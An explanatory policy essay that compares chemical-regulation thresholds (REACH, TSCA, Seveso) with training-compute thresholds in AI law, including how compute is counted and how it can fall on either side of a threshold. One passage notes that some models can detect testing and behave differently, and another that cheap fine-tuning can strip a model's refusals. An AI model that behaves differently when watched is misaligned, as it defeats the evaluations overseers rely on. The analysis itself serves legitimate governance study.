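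Companies that make the same substance register it jointly. A lead registrant submits the hazard data for the group, and each of the other companies files its own identity and tonnage. Sharing the data saves money and reduces the number of animals used in tests, but the rules don't add the companies' tonnages together. If ten companies each import 90 tonnes, 900 tonnes reach the market, but none of the ten has to provide a 90-day study.

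### Duties that apply at almost any tonnage

Some European duties depend on a substance's hazards. A supplier must classify and label a hazardous chemical in any quantity. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can also place a substance on its Candidate List of "substances of very high concern", which includes carcinogens and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. The list had 251 entries at the end of 2025, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The European Commission can move a substance from this list to a shorter one, and companies then need permission for each use. The Commission can also restrict a substance outright. Neither step has a general minimum tonnage.

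A few of these duties do have a quantity threshold. A company that sells goods containing more than 0.1 per cent of a Candidate List substance must tell its business customers, but it must notify ECHA only if the total amount of the substance in those goods exceeds one tonne a year.

The hazard rules rely on data produced under the tonnage rules. ECHA can't list a carcinogen until somebody has evidence that it causes cancer, and at 5 tonnes a year nobody has to run the long studies that would provide that evidence. ECHA partly gets around this by assessing chemicals in groups. ECHA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) describes work on lower-tonnage substances structurally similar to high-tonnage ones that ECHA had already screened. Grouping works much less well for a novel chemical than for one that resembles well-studied chemicals.

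### What ECHA found when it checked the dossiers

ECHA checks every registration dossier for completeness, but by law this check does not assess the quality of the data. In 2025 it led to 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones. ECHA also runs compliance checks, which assess whether the data meet the requirements, but it can do this for only some dossiers.

The results of compliance checks are much worse. In early 2019 the Food Packaging Forum reported that about three-quarters of the dossiers checked lacked required information. *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives figures of 81 per cent for 2019 and 88 per cent for 2020. These percentages overstate the problem across all registrations, because ECHA first checks dossiers it suspects have gaps. But a study by two German government agencies, which did not depend on ECHA's selection,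 found that only 31 per cent of high-volume chemicals had compliant registrations.

More recent figures suggest slow progress. Between 2021 and 2025, ECHA evaluated over 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 more pieces of information, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026). By then it had covered about a third of the substances registered above 100 tonnes. In 2025, ECHA examined 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint submission to file their own data, and almost all were inadequate, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026).

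A clear threshold and list of tests therefore did not produce the test results. Companies had to supply the data themselves, they received a registration number regardless of the data's quality, and an inspection might come years later or never. The EU's AI Act also lets providers test their own models, but it covers far fewer products, so the Commission could in principle read every report, which ECHA has never been able to do with chemical registrations.

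### Moving down a band during a check

The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) shows how hard it can be to stop a company from moving below a threshold. The German company BASF had registered the chemical 1,6-dichlorohexane in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. After a compliance check, the agency sent BASF a draft decision in January 2022. Four months later, BASF moved its registration down to the 10 to 100 tonne band, where the tests in Annex IX no longer apply. It explained that its one large outside customer had said it would need less.

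Under ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier* (2022), a company that moved to a lower tonnage band after seeing a draft decision had to prove its volume for the previous calendar year. BASF's figures for 2021 were above 100 tonnes, so ECHA ignored the change and demanded the Annex IX data by August 2025.

BASF appealed and won. The Board accepted that ECHA may disregard a downgrade that amounts to an abuse of procedure, but said ECHA must prove the abuse. ECHA had looked at one year's volume, and the Board found that it had failed to examine BASF's explanation. The Board did not find that the explanation was true.

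ECHA's method took little work and gave consistent answers. An inquiry into motive is fairer to a company that really has lost a customer, but it is slow, and the company holds most of the evidence. Lawmakers who want a fixed look-back period can avoid this problem by writing the period into the law.

### The abandoned revision of REACH

In October 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH. The Commission's strategy at the time included collecting enough data to identify every carcinogen on the EU market, whatever the volume, which would have closed much of the gap at low tonnages. The Commission postponed the proposal several times, and its internal quality reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue a proposal, according to National Law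 Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

Industry groups supported the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 93 meetings of Commission members with industry and 14 with civil society.

The Commission will instead make smaller changes through comitology, a procedure in which committees of national officials vote on technical measures. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, suggests using comitology to update the data that companies must submit. The procedure can change the tests in the annexes, but not the tonnage bands, which are in the articles of the regulation and can only be changed by a new law. According to the same note, 2,603 inspections in 29 countries found that one in three substances in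 imported mixtures lacked the required registration.

The bands are now twenty years old, but they have become less outdated than a dollar threshold would have, because a tonne of solvent is still the same amount as in 2006, while inflation has reduced the value of a dollar.

### Small volumes and test orders in the United States

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 has no table of compulsory tests. A company that wants to make a new chemical must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance and hand over the test data it has. A company with no test data generally doesn't have to produce any unless the EPA asks.

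New chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less can get an exemption from this full review. EPA raised the limit from 1,000 kilograms in a 1995 rule. The company must still file a notice, which EPA reviews for 30 days (*Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*). Since a rule change in December 2024, the company must wait for approval before it starts production (EPA, *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, 2024).

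The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*, combines quantity with hazard in a way that AI lawmakers could copy:

- The EPA must refuse the exemption if the substance may cause serious health effects or significant environmental damage under the expected conditions of use.
- PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, can't have the exemption at any volume.
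- The EPA assesses the risk as if the company will make the full 10,000 kilograms. A company that wants credit for a smaller volume must accept that volume as a binding limit.
- When a second company applies for the same substance, the EPA considers the combined volume. REACH has no equivalent in its tonnage bands.
- A company that later learns the substance may not qualify has 15 working days to tell the EPA.

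TSCA gives the EPA two main routes to require tests of chemicals already in use. The agency can find that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". Or, without any suspicion of harm, it can find that companies make the chemical in substantial quantities, and that substantial amounts enter the environment or many people come into contact with it. A 1993 EPA policy defined substantial production as a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year, and substantial exposure as, for example, 1,000 workers or 100,000 members of the public. For both routes, the EPA must also find that existing data are insufficient and that testing is necessary.

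The possible-risk route is hard to use because the EPA needs some evidence of danger before it can require tests. For decades it also had to write a full regulation each time it required tests. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. In 2016 Congress allowed the EPA to require tests by order instead of by regulation, and to demand data it needs for a risk evaluation without first making either finding.

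Europe's REACH requires tests from thousands of companies, and regulators struggle to check what they submit. America's TSCA let officials decide whether to require tests, and for a long time they rarely did. A system that relies on regulators' discretion needs to make it easy for them to order tests.

### Adding up dangerous substances on one site

The EU's Seveso III directive (2012) on industrial accidents is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. Its thresholds apply to the largest amount of a dangerous substance likely to be on a site at any one time.

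Each substance or hazard category has two limits, such as 50 and 200 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas. A site above the lower limit must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. A site above the higher limit must also produce a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan, and faces more frequent inspections.

A site could still hold several dangerous substances, each just under its limit. The directive prevents this with a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its limit, Q, and adds the results:

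q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

If the sum is 1 or more, the directive applies. Suppose a plant holds 0.18 tonnes of the poison gas phosgene, which has a lower limit of 0.3 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of another acutely toxic chemical, which has a lower limit of 50 tonnes. The sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the directive covers the site, although neither substance would trigger it alone. With the upper limits of 0.75 and 200 tonnes, the sum is about 0.37, so the stricter duties do not apply.

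Operators do this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. If the plant held 25 tonnes of LPG in place of the second poison, the LPG would count as a physical hazard, with a sum of 0.5, and the phosgene as a health hazard, with a sum of 0.6, so the site would be outside the directive. The separation makes sense because two toxic gases can poison the same neighbours, while a toxic gas and a flammable one threaten them in different ways. But it ignores the chance that a fire in one tank will burst another.

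### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas. About twenty minutes later some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. Fifteen people died, twelve of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and more than 260 were injured. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report in 2016.

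The store held enough ammonia, a toxic gas, to come under the EPA's accident-prevention programme, and the company had filed a plan for an ammonia leak. But the programme applies to a list of toxic and flammable substances, which did not include ammonium nitrate, an oxidiser that feeds fires and can detonate when hot or contaminated. The company therefore did not have to file a plan with the EPA for the material that destroyed the site. The Board recommended adding ammonium nitrate to the list, but the EPA left it off when it revised the programme in 2017 and again in 2024.

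Listing ammonium nitrate would have helped at West only if the threshold had been low enough. The Seveso directive lists it, with a lower limit of 1,250 tonnes for fertiliser that has passed a test of resistance to detonation and 350 tonnes for a purer grade. The building at West held only 40 to 60 tons. A regulator can therefore miss a danger by leaving a substance off the list or by setting its limit too high.

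An AI law that lists dangerous capabilities would also miss any that it leaves out. If it names biological weapons and cyberattacks, a developer could test for both and still be unprepared for a third kind of harm, just as the company at West had prepared for an ammonia leak but not for the ammonium nitrate explosion that occurred.

### Lowering the line for lead

The American threshold for reporting lead fell sharply, while most of the financial thresholds in the last section rose or stayed the same. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory normally has to report once it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a chemical in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way.

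In January 2001 the EPA cut both figures to 100 pounds for lead and its compounds, except for lead in certain alloys. It reasoned that a threshold suited to chemicals that soon break down was far too high for lead, which persists and builds up in living things, so that small releases add up over the years to a harmful amount. The agency had first proposed 10 pounds, but manufacturers disputed whether its method of measuring build-up worked for metals. The EPA settled on 100 pounds and left that question open. It expected the change to bring nearly 10,000 additional reports a year.

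The EPA could justify this change because it had a scientific reason specific to lead. The duty was also fairly light, since factories had to file a report but not run new tests. A regulator would probably need stronger evidence to lower a threshold for expensive AI evaluations.

### Replacing a listed chemical with its cousin

When a rule names one substance, companies can switch to a similar one. Bisphenol A (BPA), which can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones, used to coat the paper in most till receipts. The EU restricted it in that paper from January 2020, and many manufacturers moved to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative. In January 2023 ECHA added bisphenol S to the Candidate List because it can cause the same harms. Makers of non-stick coatings similarly replaced PFOA, a PFAS, with another called GenX, which ECHA put on the list in 2019.

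Manufacturers don't always choose similar replacements to evade the rules. A manufacturer that can no longer use an ingredient needs a substitute that does the same job in the same machines, and the best candidate is usually a molecule with nearly the same structure. That structure is often what made the first chemical harmful. Either way, the regulator has to spend years gathering evidence against the replacement.

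Regulators have responded by covering whole families of chemicals. The American exemption rule defines PFAS by three molecular structures and denies the exemption to any new chemical that contains one of them, including chemicals not yet made. ECHA is assessing a restriction on PFAS as a group, which ChemRadar describes as the agency's heaviest assessment ever. Rules this broad also cover some harmless chemicals, and companies that use those can fairly object.

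### Where chemicals and AI models differ

The most important difference is that tonnage is a proxy for exposure, with REACH then using tests to find the hazard, while training compute is a proxy for the hazard itself. Compute indicates how capable a model might be, but not how many people will use it. The closest AI equivalent of tonnage would be the number of users or the amount of computation spent on running the model. TSCA's second route to a test order would translate fairly directly into a rule that a very widely used model needs testing even if nobody suspects it is dangerous.

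Small quantities also limit harm in chemistry in a way they don't in AI. A company that makes 500 kilograms of a toxic substance can't accidentally poison a continent, and it needs a bigger factory to make a thousand times more. A developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, and so can anyone else once the weights are public. An exemption for limited release would then immediately lose its justification.

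Seveso's rule of adding quantities together works because ten tonnes of poison gas in two tanks is about as dangerous as ten tonnes in one. But two separate models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each do not have the abilities of one trained with 1.2 × 10^25. Adding up compute makes sense only when it goes into the same model, so an aggregation rule for AI has to define which training counts toward the same model.

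Chemists also have better tests than AI evaluators do. Laboratories around the world follow the same published methods for a 90-day rat study, under quality rules that let inspectors audit the work. REACH can therefore specify the exact studies required in each tonnage band. AI evaluators have few agreed methods, and some models can detect that they are being tested and might behave differently, a problem that chemicals do not pose. An AI law that listed specific tests would risk locking in ones that soon stop being informative.

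Chemical regulation moves much more slowly than AI development. Companies had eleven years to register the chemicals already on the market. BASF registered 1,6-dichlorohexane in 2013, and ECHA's deadline for the missing studies was August 2025. Leading AI developers replace their models within months, so a regulator on that timetable would receive its test results long after the model was out of use.

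## Why do AI laws use training compute, and how is it counted?

Training compute gives AI lawmakers a number that a developer can work out before the model exists, just as a chemical company knows how many tonnes of a product it plans to sell before anyone has tested it. The main defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, but argue that it is still the best available way to choose which models to examine.

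### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, makes this case in detail. So does *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, which gives largely the same reasons.

The most practical reason to use training compute is that companies know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, so they plan the computation carefully. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Other measures are available later, since companies can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model to test, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until its release.

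Compute is also easy to measure, because the developer can calculate it as a single number from figures it already has. Benchmarks, by contrast, go out of date quickly.

Outsiders can in principle check a model's training compute. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. In practice, regulators depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical means of verifying reported compute. Cloud companies' records are also less useful when a developer owns its data centres.

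The defenders' most important claim is that compute tracks general capability. It rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's "loss", the error in its predictions. In a 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times as much by about 29 per cent, but 30 per cent more compute cuts it by little more than 1 per cent. This makes compute a weak guide to the difference between two models of nearly the same scale, though it is a good one when comparing a tiny model with a huge one.

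Useful abilities also improve less smoothly than loss does. According to the Institute's article, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and about $70 million at 10^26, the American one. These figures are based on a rental price they called optimistic, and leave out salaries and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up could still afford $7 million, so the European threshold spares universities and small firms, while the American one spares nearly everyone outside the largest companies.

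### A filter that leads to closer examination

Training compute measures risk only indirectly. More compute usually means lower loss, lower loss usually means greater ability, and greater ability usually means more potential for harm. Because each of these relationships is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

They conclude from this that cruder proxies should have less burdensome and less final consequences. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. A law can require some precautions before the results arrive, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act treats online platforms similarly. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, but the number of users doesn't determine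 what the platform must do about them.

The AI Act partly follows this approach. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting actual or forecast benchmark scores. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this difficult. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because a model that needs them still poses the risk.

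Compute is also the wrong filter for some harms, because a small model can reproduce copyrighted books or reject job applicants unfairly. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model reads.

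The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

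6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of California's.

The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. A model's advertised size therefore doesn't reliably show whether the law covers it.

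A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second. If they ran at half that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

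The Commission allows either method, or any other that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so switching to arithmetic with fewer digits, which chips can do faster, does not lower the count.

### What the European Union counts

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Developers then improve the model with other methods, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

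Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to count only pre-training compute, because the research on scaling laws was about pre-training and fine-tuning typically added only about 1 per cent to the total. They also thought recalculating the total for every altered version of a model would be impractical. The AI Act instead counts the cumulative compute of all activities meant to improve the model before release. The European Commission interprets this as a general instruction to include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities.

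| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
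| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10.

Most of the exclusions have a sensible purpose. If safety tests counted, for example, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to run fewer. Excluding parent models is more questionable, because learning from a stronger model is an effective way to make a small model more capable.

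A provider has to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts and keep checking it afterwards. The Commission treats all the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so renaming an update doesn't restart the count.

The guidelines also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator that a model is "general-purpose" and so covered by this part of the Act. The model must also be able to produce text or speech, or to make images or video from text. Providers of such models must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, but only the 10^25 threshold leads to safety testing. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which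 academics and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not the kind the Act was meant to cover.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only indicative. The rules do not cover a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one thing, but they could cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

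### The one-third rule for modified models

Thousands of companies adapt models that somebody else trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company that modified it takes on the testing duties.

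For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification would have to exceed 1.2 × 10^25. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the Commission lets companies that can't find out or estimate the original figure use a substitute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the substitute is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company modifying this model without knowing its original compute would therefore face a limit nearly four times stricter.

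The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 10 billion. A fixed number would therefore have been harder on companies that adapt large models.

The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule as applying only in exceptional circumstances, and few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. This high threshold protects small businesses from duties they could not meet. However, compute is an especially poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. A developer can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to remove a model's trained refusal to help with weapons, and the one-third rule would not make them responsible for testing the result.

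### What California counts

Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the first training run and whatever computation the developer later spends on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" of an earlier foundation model, according to the text published by CounselStack. The law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid it by training with integers.

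SB 53's rule for counting compute is broader than Heim and Koessler's proposal and much less detailed than the European guidelines. It does not mention synthetic data, merged models or a margin of error. A developer could argue that generating training data is not part of a "training run", while a regulator could reply that the word "include" allows the count to cover items the law does not list.

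California's law is also unclear about companies that modify other companies' models. If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used only 2 × 10^25. On that reading, no frontier developer is responsible for the model. A court might instead count the original training run toward the company's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes it.

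Under California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a separate covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Some proposals for international treaties also set a separate limit for later training. One described in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and later training above 10^23 FLOP.

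### How one project can fall on either side

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The developer generated 5 trillion tokens with an older model of the same size and kept the best fifth. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction, so producing all 5 trillion took another 10^24 FLOP. The developer then uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

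| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommended | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Only the items that SB 53 names | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| EU guidelines, with the synthetic data kept private | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| EU guidelines, with the synthetic data published | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |

The model is the same in every row. The developer could even bring its total below the European threshold by putting the synthetic data on a public website. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material. That concern is reasonable, but the exclusion makes the total depend on something unrelated to the model's abilities. For a project ten times larger, the same choices would determine whether the total exceeded California's threshold.

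A developer that honestly estimated this project at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error, even though the true total is above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method of measurement was critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest totals in the table equals about two months of growth. This reasoning works well for a regulator that wants to find the leading models, most of which will be far above the threshold, but it is less help to a company near the threshold, whose counting method may determine whether it has to pay for months of testing.

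### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Cohere trains its own models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules, but its points still deserve an answer.

Its first objection is that compute is an unreliable guide to capability. Developers can improve a model by removing duplicates from its training data, fine-tuning it well or giving it tools, often with little extra compute. Cohere notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

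That comparison overstates the gap in compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon used about five times as much compute, though it has more than twenty times as many parameters. The better model still used much less compute, so the example supports Hooker's point, but it does not show that scale has stopped mattering.

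Cohere also argues that capability is an unreliable guide to risk, which depends on the contents of the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. It contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight, which has a well-established link to harm. But doctors use birth weight as a filter too, because many small babies are healthy and a low weight is a reason to look more closely.

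Specialised models, such as those trained on virus genomes, are the hardest case for defenders of compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler say other laws partly cover such models. Current AI laws have no separate biological threshold like the one in President Biden's executive order, and lowering their main thresholds would not provide one. The EU's 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must also be adaptable to many tasks. A model that could only design proteins would probably be outside both laws, however much compute it used.

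Cohere's complaint about unclear accounting was fair in 2024, when no official method existed. The Commission has since addressed much of it, but California has not. Cohere also objected that the rules would overlook present risks because existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. That reason no longer holds for the European threshold, which at least 30 models had crossed by June 2025, according to an estimate cited in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way.

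The defenders' best reply is that if the law had no filter, many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford to test every new model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues this and also predicts that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, since those have consistently been the most capable language models.

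Events since then fit this prediction fairly well. Sexton notes that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, both among the leaders in scale, limited access to their newest models because the models were skilled at hacking. But the prediction covers only where a danger first appears. The same ability can later spread to smaller models, a problem outside the Transformer article's intended scope.

Cohere, like Heim and Koessler, suggests updating thresholds as the technology changes and adding other measures, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Cohere also suggests defining FLOP more clearly. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, instead criticizes thresholds based on a single number as a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works.

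### How well compute separates similar models

Compute has become a less reliable guide to capability since 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concluded that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Developers now get more of their improvements from synthetic data, new kinds of training and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime counts the compute used to produce answers.

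Heim co-wrote the 2025 study, which recommends counting all computation that directly updates a model's parameters, whereas his earlier paper recommended counting only pre-training. The study says that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it and that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Training compute can understate a model's abilities. Earlier research that Heim and Koessler cite found that improvements made after pre-training can raise them as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using little compute. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP with these improvements could be as capable as one at 10^26 without them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also notes that the extra training that teaches a model to use longer computation can take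 very little compute and still improve its performance significantly.

Outsiders struggle to measure the relationship more precisely because companies keep the necessary figures secret. When Erben and colleagues wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to have published details of its training methods or how it divided its compute.

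The study therefore recommends that regulators use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, not to track a particular level of ability over time. This requires only a rough ranking, which compute can still provide, but the threshold has to rise as the leading models grow.

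## How much do better algorithms weaken a compute threshold?

A regulator that wants to test every model with a particular dangerous ability, not just the leading models, may need to lower its compute threshold over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models that have it each year. Estimates of how fast the required compute falls differ by a factor of two or more.

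### Effective compute and the erosion of a fixed line

A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using methods four times as efficient as those of 2023, the model's effective compute is 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the idea early on to combine better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms in a single graph.

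The law counts actual operations, not effective ones. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at L because a dangerous ability currently appears at that scale, and the compute needed for the ability halves every T months. After T months a developer can reach the ability with L/2, and after 2T months with L/4. After t months, the threshold that would catch the same ability is:

L × 2^(−t/T)

If the threshold L is 10^26 and t is 24 months, the effect depends on T, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given ability to halve. If T is 8 months, the compute needed halves three times in two years, to 1.25 × 10^25. If T is 12 months, it halves twice, to 2.5 × 10^25. A developer could then build a model with that ability using an eighth or a quarter of the compute at which its legal duties begin.

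By the same formula, the compute needed for an ability falls from the American threshold to the European one, a tenfold drop, in about 3.3 halvings. That takes 27 months if T is 8 months and 40 months if T is 12. At these rates, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden issued his executive order, would need between 3.7 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026.

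The formula uses the same value of T for every ability and at every scale, but much of the research since 2024 suggests that T varies.

### Estimates of how fast algorithms improve

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analysed hundreds of past models and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8 months, for a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But developers with newer algorithms also tended to use more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A 2025 critique argued that correcting for this could reduce the total gain about tenfold. Because the gains compound, even that would lengthen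 the halving time only from 8 months to about 10.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and swapped its components for older versions to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even allowing for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

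Scale explains most of the difference. The researchers also trained a series of models with up to 29 million parameters, some of them Transformers and others LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. If the trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers took as the scale of notable models in 2023, the Transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. Adding the other improvements brings the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation from tiny models, and a small error in the slope would change the result considerably.

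In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can grow with scale. A design might save 10 per cent of training compute at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

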